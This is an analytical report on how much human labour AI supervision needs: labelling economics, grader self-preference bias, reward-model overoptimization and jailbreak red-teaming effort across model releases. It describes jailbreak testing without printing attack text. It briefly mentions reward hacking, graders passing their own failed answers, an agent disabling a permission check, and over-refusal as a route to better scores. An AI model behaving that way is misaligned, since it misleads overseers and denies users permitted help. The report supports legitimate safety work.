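| s | Human spending / model spending | Human share of cost | Human hours, compared with before | Total cost, compared with before |
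|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 91% | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.04% | 2% |

People's share of the money can rise while their hours fall, so a rising share is not evidence that people are doing more work. At s = 0.5, people receive 91 percent of the money but work only 55 percent as many hours as before.

Human hours can still rise if the developer buys more supervision. If its budget stayed the same and s = 0.5, it would get 3.3 times as much supervision and pay for 82 percent more human hours. At s = 2, the same budget would pay for only 2 percent of the original human hours. A low s and generous budgets could together explain why vendors' revenue kept growing while model feedback became almost free, but growth in demand for new skills could explain it equally well.

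### What is known about s

A developer could estimate s from its own accounts, using spending and prices at two dates:

s = 1 − change in ln(human spending / model spending) / change in ln(w/p)

The calculation would have to use the price of model judgments at a fixed level of quality, because a grader that improves while its price stays the same has in effect become cheaper. Developers don't publish what they spend on model feedback, so outsiders have only indirect evidence.

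The results for everyday judgments suggest a high s. Human judges in Lee and colleagues' study rated models trained on model labels as highly as models trained on human labels. Combining both kinds of label brought no gain over human labels alone, as one would expect if the model labels contained nothing that the human labels lacked. Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining them might still help.

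Substitution seems to become harder as tasks get more complex. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimated how much labor a model can replace in sorting tasks. With two categories, moving from a small to a medium-sized setup raised the share of labor replaced from 80.4 to 91.1 percent. With 500 categories, the same move reduced the additional labor replaced by a 1 percent increase in training from 0.54 to 0.11 percent. These numbers measure the response to investment in the model rather than to its price, so they can't be converted into s.

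Some human work also appears to be indispensable, which points to an s below 1. In the formula, model judgments can make up for a complete lack of people only when s is above 1. The test set in the TikTok study, OpenAI's 518 labeled answers and the experts' corrections in *PPT-Eval* all look indispensable in this sense. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that AI capacity complements the people who review its output, meaning that more AI makes an additional reviewer more productive. That can also be true when s is above 1, so it doesn't settle whether s is below 1.

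A better approach is to hold quality fixed and count the human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) does this for statistical estimates that combine human labels for a sample of texts with model labels for the whole collection. It calculates how many fewer human labels are needed for the same accuracy when the estimate uses the model's probabilities instead of only its definite answers. Repeating this with cheaper and more expensive models would map the trade-off that s describes.

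The value of s probably varies by task. It seems to be high for routine training labels and low for test sets, policies and specialist criteria. As models take over the routine labels, more of the remaining budget goes to work where they substitute poorly, so the overall s should fall over time. The TikTok project, with its $250 test set and $34 of model labels, would already be at that stage.

### Leniency toward a model's own answers

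A model that grades answers may favor its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as graders on tasks where software could check whether an answer met each criterion. For each grader, they took answers that failed a criterion and measured how often the grader passed them anyway. They divided the rate for the grader's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favoritism.

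On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the largest Qwen 3 model showed no favoritism. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so its ratio is based on few errors. The ratio still ranged from 7 to 15 in three of four groups when the researchers compared answers that were about equally hard to grade, so subtler faults in GPT-5's failed answers are unlikely to explain all of it. On simple formatting instructions, most graders' favoritism was too small to distinguish from chance.

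Medical answers have no such automatic check, so Pombal and colleagues compared each grader with the majority vote of five models. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by almost 11. These figures are probably too low, because the five models included some from the same families as the graders and may have shared their preferences. The graders showed more favoritism on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

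In preference training, both answers in a comparison usually come from the model being trained, so leniency toward that model favors neither answer. But in rubric grading, a grader that overlooks the trained model's failures rewards them. Pombal and colleagues expect this to make models learn to exploit their graders faster, but they have not tested it.

They tested several remedies. A majority vote among models from five developers reduced the bias and was at least as accurate as the individual graders, but some favoritism remained. Dropping criteria on which the graders disagreed also helped, but left those qualities unmeasured. Grading against a rubric produced much less favoritism than choosing between two models' answers. Letting the graders reason for longer made no difference on the formatting tasks.

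Anthropic checks for a related bias before releasing a model. It asks Claude to grade records of unacceptable behavior, telling it in one condition that Claude produced them and in the other that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 graded about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was the author. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 with a clear bias of this kind. Hiding the author's name from the grader would remove this effect, but not the favoritism that comes from a model recognizing its own style.

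## How much human data a given result needs

Label counts and spending measure only how much human labor was used. Evidence of how much is needed comes from experiments in which researchers train models on different amounts of human data and compare the results. In most of these experiments, a small, carefully chosen dataset does as well as a much larger one. But the small dataset often depends on earlier human work that the researchers didn't have to pay for, and few of the experiments show whether the amount needed falls as models become more capable.

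### A thousand examples

The best-known result of this kind comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which trained the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on only 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference labels or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 percent of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, on 65 percent.

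The researchers then used a smaller model to test which features of the data mattered. Training on up to 16 times as many examples from Stack Exchange brought no improvement. Filtering out poor answers raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied prompts also helped. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people.

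Later work supports the hypothesis for style more than for skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer, worked far better on that task than the LIMA dataset. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews evidence that much of the difference between a base model and a chat model lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but argues that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. A thousand examples may therefore be enough to teach a model style, while each new skill still needs its own data.

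The 1,000 examples used to fine-tune LIMA weren't enough to make the model safe. Zhou and colleagues included 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, and LIMA then answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an allergy drug that causes drowsiness.

The figure of 1,000 also leaves out a lot of work. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, where volunteers had written the answers. On two of the sites, other users had voted for the best ones. The researchers wrote another 200 examples themselves, and they concede that the mental effort this takes is hard to scale up.

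### How far preference labels go

A reward model trained on too few comparisons has flaws that the chat model learns to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model to label the data instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

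In the simplest form of optimization, a model writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true quality of that answer, as judged by the large reward model, followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The number α reflects how much good the optimization does at first, and β how quickly the reward model's flaws take over. True quality peaks at d = α / 2β and then declines, even though the small reward model's scores keep rising. Halving β would double the height of the peak.

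More comparisons gave higher true scores and less exploitation of the reward models. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

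best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, so they can do no more than help find the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers improves only with the square root of log N.

They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labeled by a large reward model. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results, and about 95 percent when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

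Returns diminish very quickly on such a curve. Suppose a developer gets a certain improvement by going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000. Getting the same improvement again would take about 140,000 comparisons, and a third time about 2.7 million, which is beyond the range tested. A developer that only has to meet a fixed standard can eventually stop collecting comparisons. But if every model generation has to be better aligned than the last by the same amount, the number of comparisons has to grow more than tenfold each time, unless developers find more informative ones. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences.

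More data may not help models learn some preferences. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models on 15 million preference pairs from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive features in answers, but more data and bigger models made no consistent difference on subjective preferences. Training first on the forum data still improved results on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples, which suggests that free votes can replace some paid labels.

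### Skywork's nine months of curation

The fullest account of how people and models can share the work comes from the company Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 percent contained text written by models. The problem was to work out which labels to trust, and they did it in these steps:

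1. Models describe each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it is and what a good answer should do.
2. People check a small share of the pairs. They may use search engines and AI models to verify facts or run code, but have to make the final judgment themselves.
3. The researchers train a reward model on model-labeled pairs and test it on the human-labeled ones. For each pair it gets wrong, software retrieves up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieves fewer when the reward model was right but unsure.
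4. A group of models labels the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The researchers went through steps 3 and 4 eight times, covering about a million pairs.
5. They train another reward model on the human labels alone. Together with the best earlier reward model and the model judges, it decides which of the remaining pairs to keep, with no further human work.

This left 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators did the human checking over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At that weekly rate, they would have checked roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, which would have cost $8,000 to $82,000 and taken at most about 10,000 hours. The true number of pairs may be higher, since Liu and colleagues say elsewhere only that it was below 500,000. Some of the researchers also labeled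 pairs without pay, so the cost understates the labor.

The curation made a large difference. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated ones left the reward model no better than after training on the small starting set. Many of the labels were wrong. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of pairs they had thrown out and added them back, the reward model improved. Other pairs had no clear winner, such as two answers that asked the user the same question in different words. In early trials, contradictory pairs also led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

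In a test of the first round, human curation of the labels raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by models alone raised it by 0.1. Human checks were several times more valuable when annotators had better tools, though each check may also have taken longer. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the models' descriptions, and 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well.

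An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 percent of the 16 million, beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion parameters. People had checked only a couple of percent of the final training pool, so 290,000 is not the amount of human data the result needed. The unchecked pairs in the small sample were good because the whole nine-month process had already cleaned the pool they came from.

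Comparing the scores with and without human guidance is a better way to measure what people contributed. After eight rounds of filtering by models and a reward model, with no human-labeled examples to guide the judges, the score was 74.2. With human guidance it was 79.0, and reversing the bad labels raised it to 83.0. Human guidance clearly helped, but this comparison doesn't show whether 20,000 human labels would have worked nearly as well as 100,000.

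Liu and colleagues also suggest splitting a $50,000 budget evenly between 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each and 500,000 model labels at 5 cents each. People would then make 9 percent of these labels. The plan also includes several million automatically filtered pairs at a cent each, which would take it over budget.

### Sending people only the hard cases

Skywork's annotators checked pairs partly according to how clear they looked. Other researchers have automated the choice with a method often called routing, in which a model labels the easy comparisons and people label the hard ones.

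In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label an entire preference dataset, then trained a reward model on those labels. If the reward model's scores strongly favored the response GPT-4o had chosen, the case was probably easy. If they strongly favored the other response, GPT-4o had probably made a mistake, and the software reversed the label. People judged the cases where the scores were close or slightly favored the other response. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeated the process.

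On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, reward model accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent when humans labeled 6 percent of the comparisons, roughly 10,000. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent when they labeled 7 percent. Chat models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than those trained on the full set of human labels. When Xu and colleagues ran the same iterative process without human labels, accuracy barely changed.

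These savings are probably too optimistic, because the experiment reused existing human labels after changing some of them. The researchers trained a reward model on the complete human dataset and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20 percent in the summaries. The labels they then revealed a few at a time therefore already contained information from all the others. The reversals also made the labels more consistent with a reward model's judgments, which probably made them easier for the next reward model to learn.

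Cutting the number of labels by 94 percent reduces the hours of work by less than that. If the remaining 6 percent are hard cases that take three times as long as an average one, they take 18 percent of the original time.

In August 2025, Google reported an even bigger reduction for a model that detects unsafe advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarizes the method. A model labels a large pool of examples, and software groups similar ones to find where positive and negative labels overlap. Experts judge only those confusing examples. Google then trains the model on their answers and repeats the process, tracking how often the model and experts agree beyond chance.

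According to PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, Google's experiments reduced the training data from 100,000 examples to under 500 and improved agreement with the experts by up to 65 percent. That is about a 200-fold reduction, so the 10,000-fold figure in the title must describe a more favorable case. How much money this saves depends on who made the original labels. If experts at $90 an hour replaced general labelers at $16 and worked at the same speed, the labeling cost would fall about 36-fold.

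As with the TikTok comments, people who see only the uncertain cases can miss models' confident mistakes. Xu and colleagues also have people check a sample of the easy cases, but it makes up less than 0.1 percent of the data. That is enough to notice that a model is getting the whole task wrong, but not enough to notice that it consistently misses, for example, one kind of flattery.

### Whether larger models need less

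If the human data needed for a fixed result falls as models grow, supervision elasticity could be low or even negative. Each of these experiments provides some evidence on this, but none measures how quickly the number of labels needed changes with model size.

| Study | Models compared | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 and 65 billion parameters | the smaller one trained more reliably with 2,000 examples than with 1,000; 1,000 worked for the larger |
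| Gao and colleagues | reward models from 3 million to 3 billion | about 2,000 comparisons needed at every size; larger ones generally improved faster after that |
| Aouad and colleagues | reward models from 0.6 to 4 billion | same shape of curve |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 reward models from 0.6 to 8 billion | average score rose from 70.9 to 79.3 on the same data |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o as first labeler | almost no difference in accuracy once people had labeled 10 percent |

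The results mostly suggest that larger models learn more from each label. However, larger reward models didn't get past the initial 2,000 comparisons noticeably sooner, though Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. A formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a possible reason why better models would need fewer labels. In their upper limit on the gain, the number of labels is always multiplied by a factor for how well labels for one prompt carry over to others. If a better base model doubled that factor, half as many labels would give the same limit. They did not measure whether a better base model has this effect.

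Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o labeled the data 2.6 to 5.6 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o mini, but people had to do about the same amount of work to reach the same final accuracy. GPT-4o may have got more of the easy cases right but left people about as many hard ones.

Most of these experiments enlarge the model that learns from the labels, but the worry about supervision is that the supervised model might get better at exploiting a reward model as it grows. Gao and colleagues also tested this, using the same small reward model to train chat models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model exploited the reward model's flaws no more than the smaller one did. On this measure, a fivefold increase in size required no extra labels. But both models were far weaker than current ones, and neither could look for flaws in the reward model by reasoning about them.

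### Short answers and long tasks

The work judged in these experiments is always short, usually a single answer or a choice between answers. Even slightly longer work can reveal new problems. The original LIMA was trained without any conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow an instruction within three exchanges. Adding 30 sample conversations to the training data reduced the failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. It is encouraging that so few examples were needed, but the researchers had to run longer tests to discover the problem.

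An agent that works alone for hours can fail in ways that no comparison of two answers would show, such as switching off a permission check halfway through a task. None of these experiments measures how many labels it takes to prevent such failures. Their safety tests are also too small to detect rare failures. Even if LIMA had answered all 30 sensitive prompts safely, its true failure rate could have been almost 10 percent.

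How much data appears sufficient also depends on which benchmark researchers choose. Liu and colleagues found that as open reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, the standard test, their scores on other tests sometimes stayed the same or fell.

### Labor inherited from other models

Skywork's annotators checked perhaps 100,000 pairs. The models that labeled the rest included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, so Skywork inherited some of the supervision labor of those models' developers, as NVIDIA did from Mistral. Used together as judges, these models averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, while Skywork's best reward model trained only on the curated pairs averaged 85.8. That reward model also started from a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already post-trained. For the previous version, Llama 3, Meta used 10 million human-annotated examples, about 100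 times as many as Skywork's annotators checked.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much a finished model already contains. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model's weights without counting them toward its length, that length measures the information someone still has to add, whether as training examples, changed weights or a prompt.

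One study found that a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one small image, could be enough to adapt a model to a strong score on some tasks. Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter could reach the same performance. Anyone who starts from a post-trained model therefore has little left to add, because the earlier developer's data has already supplied most of what is needed. The measure also ignores the effort of finding the program, so a one-page prompt that took a team six months to write counts as one page.

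An estimate of how much human work it takes to align a model from scratch has to include inherited labor, but an estimate of what the next reward model will cost can leave it out, since Skywork didn't have to pay for it again. The difference matters most for the leading developers. A smaller company can use judgments from models stronger than its own, but the company with the strongest model can use only those from its own earlier models or from competitors' weaker ones. Skywork's success with about 100,000 human labels is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI could align its next model with so few.

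## Red-team hours across model releases

Red-teamers search for failures without knowing how many there are, whereas researchers who study labeling start with a fixed set of comparisons and can count how many a model needs. If red-teamers find nothing in a week, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Even so, developers have published some figures for the hours spent on red-teaming, which they rarely do for labeling.

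Most of the recent figures concern jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which unlock one forbidden task, from universal ones, which unlock most or all of them. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because an attacker can keep reusing it.

### From expert panels to bounties

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to red-team GPT-4, released in March 2023. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that over 400 outside testers and experts had spent more than 9,000 hours on GPT-5, or about 22 hours each.

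The number of testers grew about eightfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while METR's time horizon grew 34-fold, from about 4 minutes to 137. That gives an elasticity of headcount with respect to time horizon of 0.59. This figure is rough because a tester might work for an afternoon or a month, the campaigns covered different risks, and nobody held alignment fixed between the two models.

Around the start of 2025, Anthropic ran two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers and are trained on examples generated from written rules. In a private bounty that paid only for successful jailbreaks, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive one and opened it to the public in February 2025. In the public test, 339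 people spent about 3,700 hours on roughly 300,000 chats. Four completed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal.

The 2026 tests in the table mostly concern cybersecurity, where the newest models could do the most damage.

| Date | Safeguards tested | Testers and reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | over 50 experts | used to improve the model before release |
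| 2024 | GPT-4o | over 100 people | used to improve the model before release |
| 2024–25 | Constitutional Classifiers, private bounty | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | no universal jailbreak |
| February 2025 | Constitutional Classifiers, public test | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | one universal jailbreak |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | over 400 people, over 9,000 hours | many separate campaigns |
| June 2026 | Fable 5's safeguards (close copy), public bounty | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
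| June 2026 | Fable 5, private bounty | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Fable 5's safeguards, 10a Labs | about 20 hours | no jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, UK AI Security Institute | a few hours, then about two days | partial success |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6, four private firms | over a month | findings fixed before launch |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6, UK AI Security Institute | several rounds | universal jailbreaks in every round |
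| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | about 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | 11 candidate breaks, none universal |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, 10a Labs | over 6,700 prompts | no usable attack |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, four private firms | a testing campaign before launch | no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

### Bounties, contractors and governments

The hours in the table can't be added up or compared directly because bounties, contracts and government tests differ in who takes part and what participants are allowed to see.

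Most of the roughly 1,000 hours of bounty work for Fable 5 came from a public bounty, in which participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Only the private bounty used Fable 5 itself. Its 2,000 submissions would add up to about 20 hours if they took as long on average as the public attempts. Anthropic notes that participants had no direct programming access, which prevented heavy automation, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Real attackers may be able to do both.

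The 1,000 hours are Anthropic's estimate and imply an attempt every 36 seconds, similar to the 2025 public test's pace of one chat every 44 seconds. At these rates, many attempts must have been small variations on earlier ones, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how many different ideas people tried.

Contractors put in fewer hours but are specialists, and they work on tasks the developer has chosen. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt one approach to the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. It then completed one of the harder tasks, an exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser, and it also completed several simpler ones. It spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. These roughly ten days don't include the time it had spent developing its approach on an earlier version.

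The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets results much faster. Within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's safeguards, its testers could get the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they sometimes got it through several steps of a longer attack but could not reliably get it to complete one. AISI warned against using its time and effort to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had little time and first had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

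OpenAI gave AISI far more information about GPT-5.6 than an ordinary attacker would have. Testers could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they could immediately see how the safeguards classified each attempt. They found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

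Some government work can't be assigned to a single model. AISI began testing the biological safeguards of both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, and OpenAI described this as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch.

Experts also spend many hours testing a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology and chemistry exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise had two scenarios, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour limit, for a total of up to 512 person-hours. That is about half as much time as the Fable 5 bounty, but none of it was spent looking for jailbreaks. Adding it to the red-team total would make Mythos 5.2's safeguards look more thoroughly tested than they were.

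### Why more hours can mean better or worse safeguards

A weak model can take more red-team time than a strong one, because every failure leads to a fix and another round of testing. A developer may also spend more hours because it has more money or covers more subjects. GPT-5's 9,000 hours included work on violent attack planning, prompt injection and biological weapons, whereas the Fable 5 bounty covered only cybersecurity. The ninefold difference in hours therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was harder to secure.

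Standards also change between releases. Fable 5 came with new classifiers that block cybersecurity requests its predecessors would have answered, so testers had more safeguards to test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these safeguards as deliberately conservative. They sometimes stop harmless requests, but trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A developer can always make jailbreaks rarer by blocking more requests, which shifts some of the burden from testers to ordinary users.

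By September, Anthropic had loosened its rules to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, because defenders need this more than attackers do. One of the 11 breaks that Trajectory Labs reported consisted of finding and repairing a vulnerability, so Anthropic didn't count it as a failure, though it might have in June.

### Expert hours per serious failure

A better measure is how long skilled people need, on average, to find a failure that matters:

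expert hours per serious failure = H / F

H is the hours experts spend attacking one fixed version of the safeguards, and F is the number of different failures they find at or above a stated severity. More hours per failure means stronger safeguards, regardless of how much testing the developer paid for.

Even when testers find no failures, they can estimate a lower limit on the average time between failures. If failures turned up at a steady average rate of one every H/3 hours, H hours of testing would find three on average, and the chance of finding none would be e^−3, or about 5 percent. Finding none in H hours is therefore good evidence that the average time between failures is longer than H/3 hours.

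| Test | What counts as a failure | Hours | Failures | Hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, private | universal jailbreak | 3,000 | 0 | over 1,000 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public | universal jailbreak | 3,700 | 1 | 3,700 |
| Fable 5's safeguards, public bounty | universal jailbreak | 1,000 | 0 | over 330 |
| Fable 5's safeguards, public bounty | task-specific jailbreak | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
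| Fable 5's safeguards, 10a Labs | completed ransomware task | 20 | 0 | over 7 |
| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | exploit produced by Fable 5.1 alone | 74 | 0 | over 25 |
| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | any working exploit | 74 | 4 | 19 |
| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | any candidate break | 74 | 11 | 7 |

These numbers are very uncertain. A single universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible with a true average from about 660 to more than 140,000 hours per jailbreak. For the two task-specific jailbreaks in the Fable 5 bounty, the range is roughly 140 to 4,100 hours. Many bounty participants were probably not experts, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

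The last three rows cover the same 74 hours of work. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that its policy permitted one and that six others had produced no working exploit. The remaining four ended in an exploit, but Fable 5.1 had not produced it alone, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but its own safeguards were being tested. Someone who worries about attackers combining several models might count all four as breaks.

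Anthropic now rates jailbreaks on four scales: how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that scores badly on all four is critical. Anthropic has found no evidence of one for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, and reported the same for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. Outsiders could use such ratings to compare companies if every company applied the scales the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system.

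Access also greatly affects the measure. Suppose each of AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 took five people a full working day, or 40 hours in total. That would be about a hundredth of the 3,700 hours in the 2025 public test. GPT-5.6's safeguards need not have been a hundred times weaker, because AISI's testers were specialists who could see how the safeguards worked, and they attacked a different kind of task. A fair comparison between model generations would need the same team, the same access and equally difficult tasks.

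OpenAI prefers to bring back firms that already know its models and policies, so they don't start from scratch with every launch. With practice, these firms will tend to find failures faster each time, even if the safeguards stay equally strong. Adding a new but equally skilled team to each test would show how much of the change in speed comes from experience.

### Stronger safeguards take longer to test

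Red-teaming can become more expensive even as testers find fewer failures. To show that a universal jailbreak takes more than 1,000 hours on average, testers have to search for about 3,000 hours without finding one. Raising that threshold to 10,000 hours would require about 30,000 hours of searching. At $90 an hour, the median rate advertised for red-teaming and safety work, the cost would rise from $270,000 to $2.7 million.

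How fast testing hours grow with capability therefore depends on the standard safeguards must meet. If every model only has to withstand the same number of hours of expert red-teaming, each release needs about the same amount of testing, and the elasticity of testing hours with respect to capability is close to 0. If safeguards have to get stronger in proportion to capability, because a more capable model can do more harm, the hours needed to show that they are strong enough also grow in proportion, and the elasticity is 1.

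Anthropic has stated a fairly modest goal. It expects its cyber classifiers to hold up "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and plans to respond quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. If the goal means withstanding one expert for five eight-hour days, about 120 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak would be enough to show that the classifiers meet it. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1 come reasonably close. If it means withstanding a team of five for that long, testers would need about 600 hours.

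Bounties work less well as model failures become rare, because most participants earn nothing. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that passed a five-question biosafety challenge. If such a jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find, the prize would come to less than $7 an hour. Matching the $90 rate would require a prize of about $333,000. Nobody had succeeded in Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5, so the company continued the work as an engagement paid by the hour, partly to keep people interested.

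That switch also affects any count of supervision labor, which covers only paid hours. The hours someone spends attacking a model in a prize competition are left out if they win nothing, but the same work would be counted in full under a contract. Paid red-team hours could therefore rise even if nobody did any more testing.

### Automated attackers

Developers increasingly use other models for the repetitive part of red-teaming. An automated attacker receives a goal, tries to get the target model to carry it out, and tries again if the safeguards block it. Software then checks whether the attack worked. This allows far more attempts than a human team could make.

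Anthropic's automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target on each task. In June it completed 73 percent of its tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57 percent against Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but only 5 percent against Fable 5. Anthropic had trained Fable 5's classifiers on attacks from automated red-teamers, so the classifiers had probably learned to recognize this style of attack. In September Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 on a revised set of tasks.

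OpenAI reports its automated red-teaming in computing time. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or about 80 chips running for a year. If an hour on one chip cost $1, the search would have cost about $700,000, enough to pay human red-teamers $90 an hour for about 7,800 hours. The model solved 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks with the best universal jailbreak from this search, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI still found other universal jailbreaks for the same model that the search had missed.

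OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 200,000 hours of computing time for one part of the automated testing. The figure covers only the model under attack and leaves out the attackers, which had also become more efficient. It therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI cut the work by more than two thirds. Computing hours have the same weakness as human hours, because the total depends on the method and on what the developer decides to count.

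Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks written by these attacking models, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the prompts were written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. But half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the gain is probably not just memorization. A model can also score higher by refusing more requests of every kind, and OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, did this.

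Automated attackers also build on earlier human work. Gray Swan trained its attacker, Shade, partly on techniques people had used in its public competitions. When Gray Swan ran Shade against Fable 5.1 with 200 harmful or borderline questions, Shade got useful information for only two, both borderline. In tests with 1,810 of the prompt injections Gray Swan saved from those competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra.

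### What people still do

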